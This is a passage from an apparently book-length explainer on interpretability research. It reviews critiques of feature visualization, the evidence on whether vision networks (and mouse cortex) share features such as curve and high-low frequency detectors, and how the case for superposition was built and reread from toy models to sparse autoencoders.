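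Neither experiment bears directly on the curve neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from the network's 3 × 3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors sit mainly in the 5 × 5 branch. Scores also varied a lot between units, and a picture can be accurate even if people find it hard to use. InceptionV1 may even be a favourable case. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reported human tests on nine networks and found no interpretability benefit from larger models or more training data. The latest models were apparently less interpretable than older ones.

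Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether feature visualizations are accurate. They first altered InceptionV1 to make the method produce misleading images. They added a unit and connected it to a unit for feathers, a unit for doughnuts and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. The new unit copies the feather unit on photographs but the doughnut unit during visualization, so its visualization shows a doughnut. When they did this across the whole last layer, every unit got the wrong picture, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a second technique to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy.

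The InceptionV1 network studied in 2020 had not been manipulated, so they also tested the unaltered network. They optimised images to activate its final units, each of which represents a known class, and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. Most of the network thus processes an optimised image for a class such as "cat" differently from a photograph of a cat.

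Their last argument is mathematical. An optimised image shows where a function peaks, which says little about its other values. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 10 and reach both extremes on the same two images. On a photograph of fur, one could give 9 and the other 1. Someone who always guesses the midpoint, 5, is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no method of prediction from the extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error:

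largest error ≥ (maximum − minimum) / 2

The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that real neurons behave this badly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. *Structuring Sparsity* still uses optimised images but shows real photographs beside them. The images are made with a newer technique from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023).

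### Which of the curve evidence this affects

The claim of purity, that the neurons have no second function, is weakened the most. Knowing what activates a neuron most strongly cannot rule out weaker responses to other things, as Cammarata and colleagues warned, and purity was already one of the weaker claims. The pictures they used to find faint curves in photographs also came from optimisation, as did some of the pictures they used to label neurons in earlier layers when they traced the circuit. However, the arcs in the weights do not depend on these pictures.

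The case for causality loses the support of optimised images, but it still has the drawn curves, the rotated photographs and the random samples from every level of activation, none of which involve optimisation. Gorton replotted the original neurons' responses to synthetic curves and found the same kind of tuning. The drawings share one weakness with optimised images, because the best of them drove neuron 379 far outside its usual range. This objection applies less to the rotated photographs.

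The criticism matters more for the rest of the network. Cammarata and colleagues thought that a glance at optimised images and photographs usually reveals a neuron family's main function. For neurons that nobody examined further, there are no drawings or tuning curves to support that first impression.

No independent group appears to have rerun the full analysis in *Curve Circuits*, which follows the weights from the first edge filters to the ten curve neurons and includes a hand-built copy of the circuit. The two re-examinations studied activations, and neither was fully independent of the original team. Gorton thanks Olah for discussions and feedback, and Cammarata is a co-author of *Structuring Sparsity*. Anyone who attempts the full analysis would need to check that their copy of the network matches the original. Gorton had to correct a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 in the Lucent library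 before she could start, because a difference in one normalisation step significantly changed its behaviour.

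## The claim that vision networks learn the same features

The findings about curve detectors matter much more if networks other than InceptionV1 contain the same neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made a general claim of this kind, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

For features, "Zoom In" reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model the team had examined carefully. It showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, a second family of neurons described below, from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported that a couple of low-level features recurred in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. Readers had to judge the matches from pictures, since the paper gave no measure of similarity and no count of the neurons that lacked a counterpart.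 For circuits, it reported the same broad patterns in InceptionV1 and other models but did not compare the weights of any two networks.

In "Zoom In," Olah et al. called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They suspected that universality was true but did not know whether their low-level features were the exception or the rule. For better evidence, they wrote, researchers would have to show that many models form the same features, and not just correlated ones, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector that fire on many of the same photographs. Researchers would then have to find matching features in several consecutive layers of several models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models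 and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Universality could mean that networks contain matching neurons, that they represent the same features along directions that need not line up with neurons, or that they compute those features with similar circuits. Matching neurons are a stricter requirement than matching directions. Suppose one network has a neuron for horizontal lines and another for vertical lines, with independent and equally variable activations h and v. A second network has neurons with these activations:

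n₁ = 0.7h + 0.7v, and n₂ = 0.7h − 0.7v

The two networks contain the same information, since (n₁ + n₂)/1.4 equals h exactly. But no neuron in one network has a correlation above about 0.7 with any neuron in the other. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, so their claim about features could still be true even if individual neurons don't match closely.

### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues had looked for matching neurons years earlier, in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and the copies were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). They then took two networks at a time and correlated the activations of each unit in one with those of every unit in the same layer of the other. In the first layer, a unit's correlation with its best match ranged from nearly 1 to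 about 0.3. All five convolutional layers had some units with close matches and some without a good match, and the average match was worst in the fourth.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reported a clearer failure. They paired all the neurons of two networks as well as possible and averaged the correlations between paired neurons. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the average. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

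The choice of neurons still matters. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of successive layers and retrained the layers after them, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had kept random weights. A network thus needs a suitable set of axes, but different training runs find different ones. The early layers have some influence on which axes a network finds. When two networks shared just two early blocks, with the weights frozen, the neurons in their later layers matched much better.

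Other researchers have looked for the best matches instead of averaging over all neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared eight vision models, including image generators, image classifiers and models that learned without labels. They used 1,600 generated images and kept a pair of units if each was among the five most correlated with the other. They typically found about 50 shared concepts for a given dataset and set of models, including object contours, object parts and the colour red. Every match had to include a unit in the image generator, so the search could not find a concept that the generator lacked.

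These results are compatible. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 neurons each have a partner they correlate with at 0.9, and the other 90 correlate with theirs at only 0.2. The average is 0.27. Two untrained networks whose neurons all correlate at 0.4 have a higher average but no close matches.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of matches changes with model size. This time the two neurons had to be each other's single closest match. In vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matches followed a power law:

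matches = c × (number of neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. Matched neurons were also easier to interpret in larger models. The researchers showed a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched neurons in larger models than in smaller ones, and less often for the rest.

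The group explains this by proposing that a network gives its most useful features their own neurons and mixes the others together in a way that differs between networks. If the usefulness of the feature ranked r falls as 1/r^β, their model gives α = 1/β, so the measured exponents require a β between about 1.4 and 2. They assumed this power law rather than deriving it from how networks train. They also warn against treating the matched neurons as everything that networks have in common.

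As a claim about neurons, universality is therefore true of a minority, and in the largest models tested a shrinking one.

### Matching directions

Neurons that fail to match may still carry the same information. Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit in one AlexNet from a few units in another, and concluded that small groups of units often cover the same subspace in both networks but divide it differently. For example, one network might use six units for faces and another five. A one-to-one comparison would leave one of the six unmatched even if both networks represent faces equally well.

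Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for directions shared by three vision transformers, which were DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of all three. It converts any one model's activations into a short list of active concepts, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all three. The shared concepts included curves, animals' haunches and the faces of crowds, and the more widely shared concepts tended to be more important for reconstruction. The training rewards shared concepts, so it may make the models look more alike than they are. Some of the shared concepts did not appear when the group trained a separate autoencoder on each model. The group also found features that only DINOv2 had.

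In a separate study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers looked for curve detectors in particular. The paper describes autoencoder features from every layer of three vision transformers, with about 6,600 of the features labelled by hand. In the second layer of the ImageNet classifier, the researchers found features that respond to curves. When they repeated the radial tuning test from the InceptionV1 work, each feature responded to curves at one particular angle, and together the features covered all angles.

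This is better evidence than the 2020 pictures because the researchers varied the angle of the curve and measured the response. But it supports universality only for directions, not for individual neurons. Neurons in vision transformers tend to be polysemantic, and in every layer, human raters found the autoencoder features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Whether convolution or training data explains the matches

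The four networks that Olah and colleagues displayed are all convolutional, and that architecture might favour certain features whatever the network learns. But vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches connected by attention, also have curve features, and some of the matches in *Rosetta Neurons* involve transformers. Dravid and colleagues also ran their matching procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches and no consistent increase with size, so architecture alone does not produce these features.

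Shared training data is much harder to rule out as an explanation. Most of the networks learned from ImageNet, and the rest also learned from photographs. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the shared concepts are inherent in the visual world. On that view, common data is the reason for universality rather than a rival explanation, but the claim then covers only networks that learn from natural images. Training a network on images without curved outlines would be one way to find that limit.

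Animals provide a partial check, since they never see ImageNet during development. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) compared AlexNet with V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The researchers showed AlexNet the 362 simple shapes that an earlier study had shown to macaques. They then fitted a preferred curvature and a preferred angular position to each of 22,096 AlexNet units and 109 V4 neurons.

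The description fitted many AlexNet units about as well as it fitted V4 neurons. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.77 for one of the most V4-like units and about 0.80 for the best-fitted V4 neuron. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none came near the highest values.

The same study also shows how a match can be misleading. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer looked like a V4 neuron on centred shapes, and its correlation of 0.78 was among the highest. But its preference changed almost completely when the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, and in photographs it responded to lines at one orientation, whether or not they belonged to an object's outline. Olah and colleagues raised this problem of correlated but different features two years later.

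### High-low frequency detectors in networks and in mice

Curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision system, and neuroscientists already knew of similar cells. High-low frequency detectors are a harder test because nobody had expected them. They respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred detail on the other, such as the edge of an in-focus hummingbird against a soft background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) described fifteen of them in mixed3a, the InceptionV1 layer before the one that contains the ten curve detectors.

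Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. All of them were 29% to 33% of the way through their network, and each network had a family that covered all orientations. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, they found only candidate neurons, at three orientations.

They also made one of the few direct comparisons of circuits. In InceptionV1, the weights into these detectors come mainly from two groups of earlier neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low. A detector that responds to fine detail on the left has positive weights from the high-frequency group on the left and negative ones on the right, and its weights from the low-frequency group are reversed. The team used matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of weights as a few recurring patterns, to extract the two strongest patterns from AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet.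 In each network, one pattern looked like high frequency and the other like low frequency, and their spatial weights were nearly opposite.

This supports a shared recipe, but only for a single step between neighbouring layers. The method returns two patterns because the researchers set it to return two. They identified the patterns in the other networks from optimised images, whereas in InceptionV1 they had also tested them with drawn textures.

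Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if a feature first found in artificial networks later turned up in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026).

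They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons and trained a convolutional network overnight to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that should all excite it strongly but were as different from one another as possible. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, not far from the predicted 85%.

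For many neurons, one part of the 20 images always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a preferred texture. New images with this two-part structure produced 86% of the response to the originals, compared with 31% for images with texture throughout. About 77% of neurons preferred higher frequencies in the textured part. The group also tested artificial scenes with stripes on each side of an object's outline, and 99.1% of neurons preferred a boundary to a uniform pattern. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6% and in both for 38.3%.

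The mouse neurons do resemble the InceptionV1 detectors, but only loosely. They need a specific pattern on the fixed side, and replacing it with random pieces of photographs reduced their response to 55%, whereas the InceptionV1 detectors combine signals for high and low frequency in general. The evidence that the neurons prefer certain frequencies and boundaries also comes from the predictive network, not from live recordings. At least one co-author of the mouse study, Sophia Sanborn, already knew of the idea, since Olah and colleagues thank her for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. Still, the study's method did not presuppose a frequency boundary, so the result partly supports the 2020 prediction.

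### Similar features without similar circuits

As with the hand-built curve neurons, similar responses do not show that two networks compute a feature in the same way. InceptionV1 produces its curve detectors with arcs of positive weights in 5 × 5 grids. The layers of a vision transformer have no such grids, so its curve features must come from a different arrangement of weights. Both networks could still use the same more abstract method, such as joining short curves into longer ones, but tuning curves cannot show this. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces connections between features in different layers, but it averages over image positions, which removes the spatial arrangement needed for a comparison with InceptionV1.

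ResNet18 may use a mechanism that InceptionV1, another convolutional network, does not. Unlike InceptionV1, it has a residual stream, in which each block adds its result to its input, as in a transformer. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, proposes that ResNet18 uses this stream to recognise a feature at different sizes. The input responds to a small version of the feature and the block's result to a larger version, so their sum responds to both. He looked for channels (neurons repeated across the image) in which enlarging the small version increased the block's result and the output's responses to the two versions were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In each of two blocks, about 18% of channels met both criteria.

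Longon then mean-ablated these channels. This reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs, relative to its effect on ordinary ones, more than ablating randomly chosen channels did. The difference was small but appeared at all five enlargements he tried. He calls the findings tentative, and his criteria depend on optimised images, which are an unreliable guide to how a network processes photographs. If he is right, InceptionV1 must achieve any similar tolerance to size by other means.

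The claim about circuits therefore remains largely untested in vision, and its best support is the high-low frequency detectors. Small networks trained on arithmetic, which a later chapter covers, give reason for caution because they can reach the same answers with different algorithms. The claim about features is better supported. For low-level features such as curves, there is now evidence from quite different architectures, provided that a feature can be a direction and need not be a neuron. But the claim was too broad when applied to all features, since even networks with the same architecture and training data have units without a close counterpart, and DINOv2 has features that the other two transformers lack.

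## The evidence for superposition in 2022

Vision networks resemble one another more closely in their directions than in their neurons, but this does not explain why a network would spread a feature over several neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, and in large language models a neuron with one clear meaning seems to be rare. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless think that the nonlinear step in a layer encourages features to line up with neurons. The step acts on each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron can pass through it without disturbing other features.

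### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

InceptionV1 already had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed the car feature into its dog neurons. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that some neurons responded to both because the network could not fully separate cars from dogs. They concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate" and that mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one is present.

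This circuit shows that the network was able to keep cars and dogs apart, but not that it mixed them because it was short of neurons. The wider case for superposition rested on a general argument:

- There are more useful features than neurons. A language model, for example, seems to know of more people than it has neurons.
- Most features are rare. Hardly any words in a text refer to a given person.
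- A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

A network could therefore represent many rare features with slightly overlapping directions, although this would occasionally cause confusion between them. Elhage and colleagues credit an early version of this idea to Arora and colleagues, in which the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against, so they built small networks and chose the features themselves.

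### A network that must compress its features

The input x is a list of n feature values, which stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The small network has to squeeze them into m dimensions, where m is less than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each entry of WᵀW is the overlap (dot product) between two features' directions. The vector b contains one constant, or bias, per feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I:

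loss = sum over all features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Suppose five equally important features share two dimensions, and their directions are unit vectors 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. Two unit vectors overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with its two neighbours and by cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false signals for features 2 and 5.

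| Active features | WᵀWx | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |

The bias also lowers the correct answer from 1 to 0.69. Making the vectors about 20% longer and adjusting the bias to match would bring it back to 1, but an input of 0.5 would come out as only 0.28. As a compromise, trained networks have a slightly negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

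The last row of the table shows a failure. Features 1 and 3 cancel each other, and the output contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input. How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, the figure is 81%.

ReLU is essential to the result. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

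Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from representing features too weakly or not at all. The second, over pairs of different features, is the loss from interference. Without ReLU or a bias, each feature in the pentagon causes interference of 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 1.5, which is more than the loss of 1 from leaving the feature out. With ReLU, the negative overlaps add no loss, and the interference falls to 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. A network without ReLU never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

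### What the small networks did

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. Opposite directions have an overlap of −1, so when one feature in a pair is active, it produces a negative value for the other, which ReLU sets to zero. The pair therefore fails only when both features are active. At 90% sparsity the network represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

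A network can switch abruptly from one arrangement of features to another. In the simplest case, with two features and one dimension, the network can drop either feature or store both as W = (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the best one changes suddenly at certain levels of sparsity and relative importance. The results from trained networks largely matched these calculations. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who reproduced the experiment, found a further solution that they had missed. When both features are important and not very sparse, the network can give them nearly the same weight, about 0.7 each, which makes them hard to tell apart. He also found that some of the changes are gradual.

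With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, more shapes appeared. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension. In the trained networks, the values clustered at 2/5 and at the fractions for other regular arrangements, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

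Real features are not independent, and dependence between features changed how their directions were arranged. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions where possible. When there were too few dimensions for that, they ended up side by side or merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

In these experiments the network only stored features and recovered them. To test whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were always active, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons began to respond to several, and when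 each feature was active 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network still computed a useful approximation. It is hard to say how much superposition helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, which makes the losses incomparable.

### What carries over to real networks

The toy result is secure. People from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of it before publication, and others did so afterwards. It shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when a network must represent many sparse features in few dimensions. The experiments could not show whether real networks face this condition, because Elhage and colleagues imposed it. They chose the features, made them sparse and rewarded the network for recovering each one. From the toy results, they hypothesized that real networks may be "noisily simulating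 larger, highly sparse networks".

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition itself, and the mix of polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, as likely to generalise. It expresses much less confidence in the geometric shapes that features formed, which seemed almost "too elegant to be true", and in the sudden jumps during training. It also leaves open whether absolute value, the computation it studied, is typical. Researchers at Redwood found that the boundaries between dropping a feature and storing it in superposition looked quite different with other activation functions.

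The amount of superposition in a real network is also uncertain. Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions do not allow exponentially many usable features, because more features also means more of them active at once. Elhage and colleagues adapted a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements:

m ≥ constant × n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S))

For a fixed sparsity, the number of features n can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions m. Making each feature active 1% of the time instead of 10% raises the limit about fivefold. A later post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, suggests that the toy model may be wrong in another respect, because it penalises even tiny false signals, which real networks presumably learn to ignore.

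### Evidence from real networks

Elhage and colleagues checked the toy model against what researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, these neurons are more common in later layers. The toy model would explain this if later features are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer has to distinguish many rare cases, such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. These matches are weak evidence because the observations came before the model and nobody had measured how rare the features were. The paper lists estimating the sparsity of real features as an open problem.

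The closest thing to an experiment on large networks had appeared in June 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make language models easier to interpret by changing the activation function in their MLP layers to one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. SoLU leaves a feature concentrated in one neuron almost unchanged, since SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks a feature spread over four neurons to a quarter of its size, since SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

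If networks depend on superposition, suppressing spread-out features should hurt their performance. Models with SoLU, which suppresses these features, performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size, eliminated this drop in performance. The team had added LayerNorm to fix possible problems with training, but came to suspect that it also restored the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk. The original drop could have come from poor training or lost superposition, and LayerNorm could have repaired either.

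For each neuron, the team also spent a minute or two looking for a common theme in text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. SoLU raised the share of neurons with an apparent theme from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. *Softmax Linear Units* acknowledged that there was little evidence for superposition at the time and described its own results as moderate evidence. The team later lost confidence in measuring neurons by their apparent themes because this covers only strong activations. In the absolute-value network, for example, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others.

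### Predictions that could separate superposition from its rivals

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. In the earlier example of neurons that mix horizontal and vertical lines, both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because two features fit into two dimensions. Features might fail to line up with neurons by chance. Or a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things might respond to a single concept that people do not recognise.

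The most direct test for superposition is to find more feature directions in a layer than it has dimensions, and show that the network uses each one separately. If the features lie along independent directions, a suitable change of axes can separate them all, but no change of axes can do this when there are more features than dimensions.

The toy model also predicts that rare features share neurons more than common ones do, and that features that seldom occur together share more than those that often do. Chance misalignment gives no reason to expect either pattern. The network should also make particular mistakes when features that share a direction occur together, like the missing features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. Researchers could test this by running InceptionV1 on photographs that contain both a car and a dog.

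Two other predictions are less decisive. In the toy networks, superposition made the outputs more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to the input chosen to cause errors. But adversarial examples have other good explanations, and Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply theirs to real networks. Superposition also predicts that eliminating polysemanticity will reduce performance if neurons are scarce. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer gave toy networks enough neurons to avoid sharing and found a way to train them so that each neuron had one meaning. In some cases this did not appear to reduce performance, so a network may have polysemantic neurons even when it does not need them.

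To count features, researchers needed a way to find them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, tried sparse autoencoders soon after the toy-model paper appeared. On artificial data, the autoencoders recovered the features built into the data almost exactly, but the first results on a small language model were inconclusive.

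## How the evidence for superposition was reread, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2022, the case for superposition in language models rested mostly on a general argument and results from small artificial networks. In 2023, two kinds of study seemed to find it in real models. One looked for known features among the neurons, and the other used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that nobody had named in advance.

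### What the 2023 studies measured

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect over 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, from the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature well, one neuron tracks it. If only larger values of k work, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

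Their main evidence for superposition came from compound words. A Pythia model receives "social security" as two tokens, so it has to represent the meaning of the pair separately from the meanings of the two words. For each of 21 compounds, the group found many neurons that fired on the pair but rarely on either word without the other. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

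The summed activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Suppose, for example, that each neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for some other phrases, for which the other two output 0. No single neuron reliably identifies "social security", but the sum is 3 for that phrase and at most 2 for anything else.

Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, they also found large input weights combined with negative biases, a pattern linked to superposition in toy models. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have only one meaning. Removing a single neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

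The experiment shows a feature spread over polysemantic neurons. It does not show that the model has more features than dimensions, because 21 compounds is far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer. That claim relies on the enormous number of phrases a model might need to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues also warned that a probe cannot easily distinguish superposition from composition. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons only because "living", "female" and "soccer player" each have their own.

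The SAE studies instead measured how interpretable the learned features were. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M and scored the entries automatically. A language model described each entry from text that activated it, then used the description to predict the entry's activations, with better predictions giving a higher score. The dictionary entries scored better than directions from other methods, and the group repeated the scoring on randomly chosen text to check that the result did not depend on the strongest activations. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues used SAEs on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

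A high score for a dictionary entry does not show that the model uses that entry. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so its size does not show how many features there are. For example, they can train a dictionary with 98,304 entries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons that need no shortage of space

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Before training, each feature happens to be connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Training can amplify this difference until only that neuron represents the feature, particularly if training also rewards sparse activations. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

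With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. In half of these cases the two connections have opposite signs. ReLU then removes the interference, so nothing forces the features apart. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore:

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and still gives 4 in a network of 4,096. The counts in small trained networks of these sizes closely matched the formula.

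Each training input in this experiment contained only one feature, so features sharing a neuron never caused a mistake. One critic predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needed to be measured. Their explanation also fits "social security" less well than it fits polysemantic neurons in general. It predicts that each feature ends up on one neuron, but "social security" was clearest in the sum of three.

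Some neurons may also appear polysemantic only because of how researchers count meanings. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that made a neuron respond to several concepts shared a word. A neuron that detects only the word "bank", for example, would appear to respond to both finance and rivers.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated error. This definition doesn't refer to neurons, so finding a neuron with several meanings is not enough to establish superposition.

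### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy model, each feature had one direction and a strength. Days of the week do not fit this scheme well, because Thursday is not a stronger version of Tuesday, and the week cycles from Sunday back to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the seven days in order around a circle.

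A circle lies in a plane, but a plane could also contain two ordinary features. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts of a location, while dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together. The coordinates of a point on a circle, cos θ and sin θ, meet neither condition. They are not independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and they are active together at most angles, where neither is zero. Real activations meet such definitions only approximately, so the group measured how reducible features were.

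"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar entries of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by how irreducible they looked. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which form circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The paper then tested whether models use such circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". It replaced the circle coordinates at the word "Monday" with those of another day and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral and 29 for Llama.

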